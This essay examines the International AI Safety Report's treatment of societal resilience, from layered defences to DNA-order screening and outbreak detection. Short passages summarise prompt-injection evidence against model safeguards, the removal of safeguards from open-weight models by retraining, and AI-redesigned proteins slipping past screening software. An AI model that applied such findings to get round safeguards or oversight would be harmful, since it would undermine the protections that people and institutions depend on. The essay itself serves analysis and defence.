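# Societal resilience in the International AI Safety Report: defences outside the AI model

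## What the report is and how resilience came into it

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring scientific review of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform many kinds of task, from answering questions to writing software. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

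The 2026 edition has a section on societal resilience, which is how well a society can resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks or harms from AI. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders for dangerous sequences, organisations can keep offline backups to restore their computers after an attack, and schools can teach pupils how to judge a suspicious video. None of these measures changes an AI model, so they can still work when the developer's protections on the model have failed. Resilience came into the series late, probably partly because of how governments set the report up.

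### The mandate and the authors

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The governments there agreed to support an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, so that they could base their decisions about the technology on shared evidence. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) was the interim version, delivered to the next summit, in Seoul, six months later. The first full edition came out before the Paris summit of February 2025, and the second before the India summit of February 2026.

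More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. A team of just over 30 people wrote it, under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe two rounds of review. Outside specialists first comment on early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to an Expert Advisory Panel of government nominees, to senior advisers such as the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and to reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the companies whose products are the report's main subject could comment before publication. The secretariat is split between the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, but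 the writers have full discretion over the content, including which comments to take up.

The panel is usually described as representing "over 30 countries and international organisations". The abstract of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) lists 29 nations, the United Nations, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Union. Thirty nations nominated members for the 2025 edition. The United States has since dropped out, though its Department of Commerce had supplied a panel member for both the interim report and the first full edition. Researchers at American universities are still among the report's writers and senior advisers.

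Neither full edition makes policy recommendations. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, says that the scientists' role is to describe the evidence, while policymakers decide how to balance opportunities against risks and how cautious to be where a risk remains ambiguous. Recommendations would probably also be hard to agree on, because the contributors disagree about how fast AI will improve and how severe its risks may become, and the governments that nominate the panel regulate AI differently. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), published at the launch of the second edition, Bengio said that AI was still advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

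This restraint limits the report's usefulness on resilience. The 2026 edition describes many measures and acknowledges how little evidence there is for most of them, but it doesn't rank them or advise ministers on which to fund first.

### The evidence dilemma

Both full editions centre on an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change fast, but evidence about their effects on society comes in slowly. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or unnecessary measures, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to a harm that appears suddenly. Bengio gives the example of students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. A school that waited for good statistics would have received them after the cheating had spread.

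The 2025 edition ran into the same difficulty before it was published. Its writers stopped adding evidence on 5 December 2024. Before publication in January, OpenAI shared early test results for its o3 model, which did much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and of scientific and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front explaining that the report's risk assessments predated this advance. He wrote that on one test of abstract reasoning, o3 had achieved a breakthrough that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach.

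In 2025, Bengio described two partial solutions to the dilemma. Companies and governments can set up early warning systems that trigger particular protections when new evidence of a risk appears, or they can require a developer to produce evidence of safety before releasing a model. Both put the burden on the developer. Some resilience measures ease the dilemma in a different way, because they are useful whether or not the AI risk turns out to be real. A stock of antibiotics helps in a natural outbreak, and an offline backup protects data against a burst pipe or an ordinary criminal. A government therefore wastes less by buying such things too early than by passing a bad law too early.

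This reasoning does not apply to every measure. Bengio and colleagues point out that targeted measures are hard to design without knowing which risks are most likely or most serious. A detector for AI-generated video, for example, is of little use against anything else. The dilemma is therefore as serious for tools of this kind as it is for regulation.

### Models, weights and safeguards

A general-purpose AI model can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. The report excludes narrow AI, such as a program that only reads X-rays. It also distinguishes models from systems. GPT-4 is a model, the mathematical engine, while the ChatGPT app is a system that combines a model with a user interface, content filters and other components.

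Developers build these models by deep learning. Each model is a network of simple processing units in layers, and every connection between units has a strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm runs through very large numbers of examples and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, to improve its later outputs. The resulting knowledge is stored in the weights, not in rules that someone wrote. A large model can have trillions of weights, and even the developers understand little about what most of them do. Anyone with the file of weights and powerful enough computers can run the model.

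Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, such as R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The developer of a closed model, such as GPT-4, keeps the model file and lets other people send requests through a service it can monitor. The difference matters most when something has gone wrong. The developer of a closed model can correct it or switch it off for everyone, but nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model or make sure that each copy receives a safety update.

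A model-level safeguard is a protection inside the model or in the service that runs it. Developers build some safeguards into the model through training. They train it towards answers that human evaluators rate more highly, or write their own attacks and train it to refuse them. Other safeguards are part of the service, such as filters that catch dangerous requests or outputs and monitoring that detects suspicious patterns of use. Someone who downloads the model's weights does not get the filters or monitoring, and can often remove the trained safeguards with further training.

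These protections can fail even on a closed service. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) gathered the evidence in the *International AI Safety Report*'s November 2025 update on safeguards. One group of researchers invited the public to try "prompt injection", which means feeding a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards, and collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. According to developers' own figures for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, attackers who had ten attempts succeeded about half the time, although the rate had been falling. Newer models may well resist attacks better, but the case for resilience requires only that some attacks continue to succeed, and nothing in this evidence suggests that they will stop.

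### Resilience from one edition to the next

Five documents make up the series so far. The titles of the chapters on managing risk already show part of the change.

| Document | Published | Contributors | Treatment of risk management | Place of societal resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | Chapter 5, "Technical approaches to mitigate risks" | No section |
| First full edition | January 2025 | 96 | Chapter 3, "Technical approaches to risk management" | No section |
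| First Key Update | October 2025 | | Mainly about capabilities and risks | Outside its main subject |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | | Technical safeguards and company frameworks | Last of four layers, with no discussion |
| Second full edition | February 2026 | Over 100 | Chapter 3, "Risk management" | §3.5 and a paragraph of the executive summary |

The interim report's contents list runs from training more trustworthy models through monitoring to fairness and privacy. As its summary explains, the report covers technical methods of reducing risk and leaves out policy interventions. This left little room for resilience, since quarantine plans, medical stockpiles and public education are mostly matters of public policy. Bengio nevertheless acknowledged that society's response would matter a great deal. According to the summary, experts often disagree about the dangers of AI because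 they have different expectations about what steps society will take to limit them, or how well those steps will work.

The first two documents come close to discussing resilience in their sections on market concentration and "single points of failure". A few companies supply most general-purpose AI, and if banks and hospitals everywhere come to depend on the same few systems, one bug or vulnerability could disrupt all of them at once. This is a weakness in how society relies on AI, and refusal training would not fix it. Both documents cover it in their chapter on risks, however, while the chapter on remedies concentrates on AI systems and their developers. The 2025 summary does describe several layers of defence that combine technical monitoring with human oversight, but all of them surround the AI system.

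In October 2025 the report's chair, Bengio, and its two lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, introduced shorter "Key Updates" between editions. They explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could no longer keep up. The first update covered progress in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation, and what it meant for biological risk, cyberattacks and human oversight of AI.

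The second, a month later, covered safeguards and briefly mentioned societal resilience. Bengio and colleagues described four successive layers of protection: training methods, safeguards in the deployed product, monitoring after release, and societal resilience. They included the last layer "for comprehensiveness" and left discussion of it to the 2026 edition. Their short definition of resilience used the verbs "resist, recover from, or adapt to". The 2026 edition added "absorb", meaning the capacity to keep essential functions going during a shock.

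The 2026 edition gives resilience eight pages, under the title "Building societal resilience". Technical safeguards get twelve pages and developers' risk management practices fifteen, so the earlier emphasis on these remains. The section on open-weight models, which closed the chapter on risks in 2025, is now in the chapter on risk management, directly before resilience. The executive summary follows the same order. Bengio and colleagues first explain that open-weight models cannot be recalled and that their safeguards are easier to remove. In the next paragraph they write that risk management measures will likely fail to prevent some incidents, and they name three ways to prepare: stronger critical infrastructure, tools to detect AI-generated content, and institutions with the capacity to respond to unfamiliar threats. They do not present resilience as a remedy for open-weight models in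 particular, though a reader of both paragraphs could reasonably ask whether it is one.

### A narrower scope

The 2026 edition added resilience but narrowed the report's overall scope. It concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the topics that the 2025 edition covered but this one does not. Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for the narrower scope. First, the evidence dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is thinnest, so careful analysis is most useful there. Second, a narrower report can complement broader ones, especially the work of the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

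Because of the cut, the examples of resilience in §3.5 mostly concern biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, and AI-generated fakes and manipulation, with some measures that apply across all of these and a short passage on jobs. Market concentration and single points of failure no longer have their own section. The report still covers how a failure in one part of society can spread to another, but the most direct treatment of what happens when a whole economy depends on a few AI suppliers is in the earlier editions, which are still worth reading for anyone interested in resilience.

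### Since February 2026

The UN panel, co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven domains, including economic effects, human rights, and child safety. In its press release, the panel restates the evidence dilemma almost exactly, saying that governments need science to govern AI well but may lose the chance to act before the science is settled. The panel is a separate body, and its report does not update the International AI Safety Report.

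News and web searches in early December 2026 turn up no third Key Update and no announced date for a third edition, though either may still be on the way. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025), a web page last revised in June 2026, reports two updates since January 2025. The summits that have set the timetable so far will continue, and Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* records that organisers have announced hosts through 2028. For now, §3.5 remains the series' fullest treatment of resilience. It uses evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover the attacks, accidents and new defences of 2026.

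## How the report defines resilience and fits it among other safeguards

In §3.5 of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures by the four verbs in their definition: resist, absorb, recover and adapt. The societal systems they mean include healthcare, education and finance. They argue for building resilience because safeguards on a model may fail once people are using it, and because some harms come from the way an AI system interacts with other software, organisations and people, which its developer cannot control. For example, a hospital that hands its appointment line to a chatbot may have nobody left who can do the job when the chatbot breaks down, and filtering the model's outputs would not solve that problem.

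### The four functions

Resistance measures are taken before a shock to make it less likely or less severe. Absorption measures keep critical functions going during the shock. Recovery measures restore normal service afterwards, and adaptation measures change the system so that the next shock does less damage. Bengio and colleagues draw this scheme from research on disasters and critical infrastructure.

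An invented case shows how the functions work. Criminals use an AI model to write convincing emails to a hospital's staff and to search its servers for faults. The hospital resists by requiring a second proof of identity at login, so that a stolen password is not enough, and by looking for the same faults itself. The criminals get in anyway, through a supplier's forgotten account, and start encrypting files. Because the hospital has split its network into segments, and software cuts off the infected one, radiology loses its computers but intensive care does not. The emergency department switches to paper charts. The hospital absorbs the attack by staying open, although it treats fewer patients that week. Engineers then wipe the infected machines and rebuild them from a backup kept offline, so the hospital can recover without paying a ransom. Finally, it adapts by closing old accounts and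 reporting the attack to the national cybersecurity agency, which warns other hospitals.

The functions differ in when a measure takes effect, which may be long after someone has to pay for it. The hospital had to split its network and copy its data before the attack, though these steps only helped during and after it. The functions also overlap, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the warning from one hospital's adaptation helps the next hospital resist.

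The main table in §3.5 sets the four functions against three areas of risk and adds a row of measures that apply across all of them. This is a shortened version:

| Risk | Resist | Absorb | Recover | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical attacks | Screening of DNA orders and customers | Early detection, contact tracing, quarantine | Stockpiles of medicines and equipment | International biosecurity governance |
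| Cyberattacks | Multi-factor login, vulnerability checks | Network segmentation, automatic shutdown | Offline backups | Security incentives, incident reporting |
| Synthetic media, crime and manipulation | Media literacy, disclosure of synthetic content | Real-time detection and labelling | Corrections and notifications | Legal liability |
| Cross-cutting | Public education, outside audits, simulations | Designs that keep a human in the loop | Incident response protocols | Insurance, standards |

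The examples come from earlier risks that did not involve AI, so many of the measures have already been used, but against ordinary outbreaks and human hackers. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well they work when AI is involved. The table also doesn't show how ready each measure is. It gives equal space to incident response in cybersecurity, which is fairly mature, and algorithms for detecting AI-generated content, which are at an early stage. It also has no row for accidents in which people lose control of an AI system, although the human-in-the-loop designs in the last row are partly meant for them.

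### The Swiss cheese diagram

Bengio and colleagues describe resilience as a societal layer of defence-in-depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that one can stop a harm that another misses. They illustrate the idea in §3.2, on risk management practices, with infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing all fail sometimes, but together they cut infections substantially.

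A diagram there shows the layers as slices of Swiss cheese. Each hole is a weakness in one layer, and a threat leads to harm only if it passes through a hole in every slice. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the first in the series, already uses this image to argue against relying on any single line of defence. The slices are the four layers that Bengio and colleagues named in the November 2025 update. In the order a threat would meet them, they are training, deployment, monitoring after deployment and societal resilience. Monitoring includes tools such as watermarks, which help investigators trace AI-generated content.

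The reasoning behind the diagram is arithmetical, although the diagram has no numbers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that if layer *i* misses an attack with probability *m*ᵢ, and the layers fail independently, the probability that the attack succeeds is the product of all the *m*ᵢ.

Take some invented figures. People make 1,000 attempts to use an AI system for attacks on hospitals. The model's training lets through 0.3 of them, the filters 0.4 of those that remain, monitoring 0.5 and the hospitals' own defences 0.5. The number of live attempts falls from 1,000 to 300, then to 120, 60 and 30:

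0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03

No single layer stops more than 70% of the attempts that reach it, but together the layers stop 97%, so weak layers can still be worth having. A watermark doesn't block anything by itself, so the figure for monitoring assumes that someone acts on the findings.

### When layers fail together

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. In the example, this means the filters let through 40% of the requests that got past the model's training, the same share as for requests in general. This is unlikely with real attackers, because a person clever enough to get past one safeguard is probably better than average at getting past the next.

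Suppose instead that 200 of the 1,000 attempts come from skilled attackers, who get past every layer 90% of the time. The other 800 come from amateurs, who get past the four layers 15%, 27.5%, 40% and 40% of the time, which leaves each layer's overall average unchanged. About 131 skilled attempts and 5 amateur ones now succeed, a total of 136 instead of 30, although each layer would score the same as before if tested alone on the full mix of attackers. In the worst case, every attempt that beats the training also beats the other three layers, so 300 get through and those layers add no protection.

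Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point with ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if the failures are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai also compared seven techniques for making AI models safe with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or developers' unwillingness to make the sacrifices safety requires. They tentatively concluded that many of these conditions would defeat several techniques at once, though with notable variation between techniques. Because the comparison was theoretical, it does not provide a correlation figure for the calculation above.

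Nuclear engineers call a fault that defeats several layers of defence at once a "common cause failure", and they design against it. According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), plant operators can buy safety equipment of different designs or from different manufacturers, in case one has an unknown defect. This approach is harder to apply to AI because AI systems vary much more than reactors, which fail in a limited number of familiar ways. Engineers also find it harder to estimate how often an AI safeguard will fail.

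This strengthens the case for resilience. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the others, even if it is less reliable on its own. They considered only training and design methods, but their argument also applies to measures outside the AI system, which are probably the most independent layer in the diagram. A cleverly worded request that gets past a model's training may well get past a filter built on a similar model, but it won't help a criminal who lacks the second proof of identity that a hospital requires at login.

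They are not fully independent, however. A skilled attacker may also be good at breaking into hospitals, and a defender who relies on an AI tool may share a weakness with the model behind the attack. The developer's layers can also fail together, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer avoids both the developer's filters and its monitoring.

### What the multiplication leaves out

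The product counts how many attacks succeed, and ignores how much damage each one does. Of the four functions, only resistance is mainly about stopping attacks, so the 0.5 for hospitals in the example stands for resistance alone. Absorption and recovery work on the other part of the sum:

expected loss = attempts × share that succeed × loss per success

Suppose that each of the 30 successful attacks disrupts a hospital's normal service for 20 days, a total of 600 days. If split networks and offline backups cut each disruption to 5 days, the total falls to 150 days, although the same 30 attacks succeed. Without these measures, the layers would have to let through only seven or eight attacks in 1,000 to keep the total that low. Adaptation then lowers the share of later attacks that succeed or the loss from each.

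The diagram therefore understates what resilience can contribute, because it shows resilience only as one more barrier. But the benefit depends on the kind of loss. Backups can restore a hospital's files, but they cannot retrieve patient records that criminals have copied, and no recovery plan can bring back a patient who died during the disruption. Resistance matters more than recovery when the worst losses are permanent.

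### Harms with nothing to block

Bengio and colleagues wrote in the 2025 edition that methods like defence-in-depth, or layered safeguards, focus on accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and are "not generally sufficient to manage more complex systemic risks". Systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market, come from the wide use of AI across society. The 2026 edition makes a weaker claim in §3.2, that layered measures "may play less of a role" against systemic risks, and refers readers to §3.5.

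§3.5 of the International AI Safety Report seems to contradict this. It describes resilience as a defence-in-depth approach and applies all four functions to the labour market, with measures ranging from monitoring at-risk occupations to unemployment insurance and retraining.

The passages are compatible if "defence-in-depth" has a different meaning in each, though Bengio and colleagues do not spell this out. In §3.2 it means successive layers, any of which can stop a harmful event, while in §3.5 it means only that society should avoid depending on a single measure. When thousands of firms lawfully give some of their employees' work to software, there is no attack to intercept, so the Swiss cheese calculation, which multiplies the shares of attempts that get past each layer, does not apply. Absorption still makes sense here, because insurance can support a household after a job loss. Resistance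 fits less well, because the measures that Bengio and colleagues suggest would give early warning of job losses or spread the benefits of AI more widely, but would not block the losses. Recovery is also harder to tell apart from adaptation, because the old job may never come back. The four functions are still a useful checklist for such risks.

### Other ways of dividing the subject

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already divided the subject differently, along a chain of cause and effect. Someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, somebody uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm leads to a wider impact. Safeguards on models act on development and spread. Bernardi and colleagues call measures that act later in the chain "adaptation", and divide them into three kinds. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more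 costly, defence stops the use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the wider impact. If criminals are sending fake emails to steal a company's secrets, the company can make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance), train them to recognise such emails (defence) and keep some misleading documents on its servers to confuse whoever buys the stolen files (remedy).

They argue that restricting capabilities gets harder as AI gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later another company, Mosaic, offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A government that relied only on controlling such a capability would have to police more and more small developers.

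Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" and "resilience" differently from the 2026 edition of the report. Their overall subject is adaptation, and they define resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting through a repeated cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses and checking whether they worked. The 2026 edition makes resilience the overall subject and treats adaptation as one of its four functions. Bernardi and colleagues' categories of avoidance and defence both correspond roughly to the report's "resist". Their third category, remedy, covers both absorption, such as backup power that keeps a hospital running, and recovery, such as a plan to restart the electricity grid. The report's scheme is thus more detailed about what happens once a shock arrives and less detailed about what comes before.

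That extra detail allows for deterrence, which has no clear place in the report's table. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish making misuse difficult from making punishment likely. Their examples include criminal penalties for election interference and international cooperation to prosecute cyberterrorists. The closest equivalent in the table is legal liability for synthetic media, which Bengio and colleagues list under "adapt".

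Bernardi and colleagues also cover a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems efficient, without anyone intending harm. They suggest limits on automation in high-stakes fields, mandatory human oversight of some decisions, and powers for government agencies to remove a harmful AI decision-maker from a critical role. They offer these as illustrations and make no claim about how well they would work.

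A more recent division comes from a conference in Singapore in May 2026, where more than 100 contributors from 13 countries discussed priorities for technical AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), from the previous year's meeting, has three research areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. It treats resilience as part of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) made societal resilience a fourth area because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. This support for the International AI Safety Report's approach is not fully independent, since Bengio was on the steering committee and Casper and Mindermann had both worked on the report.

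Casper and Mindermann add "identify" before the report's four verbs, and much of their resilience area is about finding out what AI is doing in the world. It includes tracking who uses large amounts of computing power, tracing harmful models to their origin, and showing outside authorities the AI that developers use only inside their own companies. It also covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. Agents could, for example, carry identity credentials so that investigators can trace their actions, and build up reputations that other parties can check. §3.5 does not cover internal use or this kind of infrastructure for agents, but Casper and Mindermann exclude policy research, so measures such as insurance and retraining largely fall outside their scope.

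The borders between layers of safeguards are partly a matter of convention. The November 2025 diagram places watermarking under monitoring, the Singapore document places it under societal resilience, and the report's table lists the disclosure of synthetic content under "resist". Anyone multiplying real failure rates across layers will have to avoid counting the same measure twice.

Casper and Mindermann list stronger societal resilience among the priorities for open-weight models, arguing that nobody can rely on prevention alone once a model's weights are public. The 2026 edition leaves this connection implicit.

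None of these schemes measures how resilient a particular country is. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) outlines a way to do this. Researchers would define the outcome they care about, such as resilience to a shock that forecasters expect, identify the capacities that should produce it, then choose directly measurable indicators of each capacity. §3.5 contains little such measurement. Its one international comparison is a World Economic Forum survey that asked 409 people from 57 countries about preparedness for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the answers may reflect confidence more than capacity.

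## Defences against biological and chemical attacks

An AI model can explain how a disease agent works or help someone plan an experiment, but an attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. These requirements are bottlenecks. A supplier can refuse an order or report it to the police, regardless of which model gave the advice or whether its safeguards held. This is why checks on synthetic DNA orders are so important among the biological and chemical defences in the report's table.

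The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo shows how hard the practical work can be. In the early 1990s it had plenty of money and members with scientific training, yet historians know of no deaths from its biological attacks. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, so chemical weapons were easier to make, at least for this group. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026), warns that technical barriers in biology are falling quickly and that governments lack the capacity to enforce their controls at the same pace.

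Most of the defences in the row are against biological attacks. Screening DNA, tracing contacts and quarantining people do little against chemicals, which don't reproduce or spread like an infection. The closest equivalents for chemical attacks are controls on the sale of ingredients and local stockpiles of antidotes.

### A trial of novices in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the skill bottleneck directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 novices a series of hands-on laboratory tasks that together imitate the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to work with AI models and 76 to use only the internet.

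Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but these differences were not statistically significant either. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI either reducing a novice's chances of success or more than doubling them.

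The trial does not settle the matter for late 2026. Models have improved a great deal since then and can now carry out long tasks with much less supervision, and people have had more practice using them. Only nine participants finished the core tasks, too few to detect anything but a very large effect, and a trial of novices provides little evidence about trained biologists. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, write that automated laboratories and AI agents compound the risk. Both could reduce the need for laboratory skill.

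Of the 153 people, 144 failed, with or without AI, which may be a more useful result for planning. The practical barrier existed in 2025, but a government would be unwise to count on it lasting. Controlling materials is likely to be a better long-term defence, since it depends less on the attacker's skill.

### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories order DNA from companies. A researcher sends the sequence of nucleotides (the chemical units of DNA), and the company makes the molecule and ships it. In 2006 a customer bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted the order adequately. Mehta and Hopkins list this among the episodes that exposed weaknesses in existing safeguards.

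Screening begins with software that compares the ordered sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that the first official US guidance, issued in 2010, told companies to use the government's lists of controlled agents for this comparison. British guidance is similar. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, it treats a sequence as a concern if it contributes to disease or toxicity and its closest match is a regulated agent, unless an unregulated organism also has the sequence.

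A vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so a match doesn't show bad intent, and the provider also checks the customer. The British guidance asks providers to verify the customer's identity for every order, to have customers update their details every 18 months and, for some sequences, to obtain proof of legal authorisation. ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, guidance from the US health department, also covers later transfers. It recommends that suppliers verify each recipient of a sequence of concern and that everyone involved keep records of its transfer.

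Some companies screen orders themselves, while others pay a specialist firm to do it. Large providers have long shared rules through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, partly so that a customer turned away by one company cannot go to the next. Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 major providers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

The targets set by Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, suggest how much remains to be done. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of providers of DNA and synthesis machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of providers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. They also want to keep attackers uncertain about which companies might let an order through. This makes progress hard to measure in public, because a published list of weak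 suppliers would help attackers as well as regulators.

AI protein design tools can produce sequences that nobody has catalogued, which creates a further problem for software that looks for resemblance to known threats. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025, *Science*) tested four screening programs on AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. The programs did not detect them reliably. The researchers then worked with the suppliers on a fix, after which the programs caught on average 97% of the designs most likely to work. The team relied on computer predictions, however, and did not make the proteins to test whether they were harmful.

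Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, gave four recently updated screening programs a harder test. Two did well without further changes, exceeding the standard in the American framework of the time, and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz, who works at Microsoft and also took part in the *Science* study, still thinks new approaches to screening are urgently needed. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes one possible aid, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, a proof of concept that watermarks AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. A watermark can help a DNA company only if the design tool added one, so the ordinary checks would still be necessary.

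### What the law requires

In December 2026 neither American federal law, EU law nor British law imposes a general duty on DNA companies to screen every customer's orders.

| | Instrument | Whom it covers | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and through them their suppliers | Loss of funding, exclusion for up to five years | Issued, fully in force from October 2027 |
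| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Up to 5% of annual global revenue | Under negotiation |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | All providers and users | None | Published, voluntary |

The Biden administration's 2024 framework tied federal research funding to the use of suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, but it came out 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers must now send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a verified screening service, check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The first stage of the 2024 framework applied only to sequences of 200 nucleotides or more, according to *A risk-based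 framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

The new policy also replaces a system that relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology will set standards, verify the screening services and test them with simulated attacks, while the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Because laboratories can print DNA on their own benchtop machines, new machines will have to block any job that a verified service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

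The policy's main weakness is its limited reach, since an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and may undercut a competitor that does. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news report, relays further criticisms from American biosecurity experts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules don't cover benchtop machines already in use, since the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money for so much work in so little time.

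Congress could close the gap for private buyers. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter supporting such a law, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Leaders of American DNA companies also signed it, which is more telling because their companies would have to do the screening.

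The European proposal, from December 2025, is broader than the American policy because it applies regardless of who funds the customer. It also covers benchtop machines, and White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* notes that an advisory group would monitor new dangers, including those from AI models in biology. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. But the screening rules are part of a much larger law, and Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026) reported in June that ministers disagreed about drug companies' exclusive rights, which could delay the rules even though that dispute is unrelated to biosecurity.

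### Early detection, tracing and quarantine

If an attacker gets past these controls, early detection limits how far an infection spreads before anyone responds. If infections double every *d* days, an outbreak detected *t* days earlier is smaller at detection by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). With a doubling time of four days, for example, detecting the outbreak eight days earlier leaves responders with a quarter as many infected people to find.

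How much warning a detector gives depends heavily on what it is compared with. *Measurement of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in wastewater tracks community infection dynamics* (Peccia et al., 2020) followed the coronavirus in the sewage of New Haven, Connecticut. The signal came six to eight days before the corresponding test results were publicly reported and one to four days before hospital admissions, but at most two days before the dates on which patients gave their samples. Most of the lead over reported test results came from slow reporting, so faster laboratories might have gained nearly as much time. Routine sewage tests also look for particular known pathogens and could miss a new one.

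The American BioWatch programme monitors the air for biological attacks. Its collectors draw air through filters in more than 30 metropolitan areas, and laboratory staff test the filters for a short list of agents. Results can take up to 36 hours, which is soon enough to help with a disease that takes days to develop but far too slow for a nerve agent. The US Government Accountability Office (2015) found in *Biosurveillance* that the Department of Homeland Security still lacked reliable information about the ability of the system, in use since 2003, to detect an attack.

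Once doctors suspect a particular disease, they need a test for it. The Nebraska Public Health Laboratory developed and validated one for Andes hantavirus in under 72 hours, according to Twist Bioscience's *Genes, planes, and automobiles*. Twist supplied the synthetic DNA, so this is a vendor's account of its own product, but it illustrates how strict screening of DNA orders can also slow down the defence by delaying legitimate ones. Atanda (2026) writes in *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

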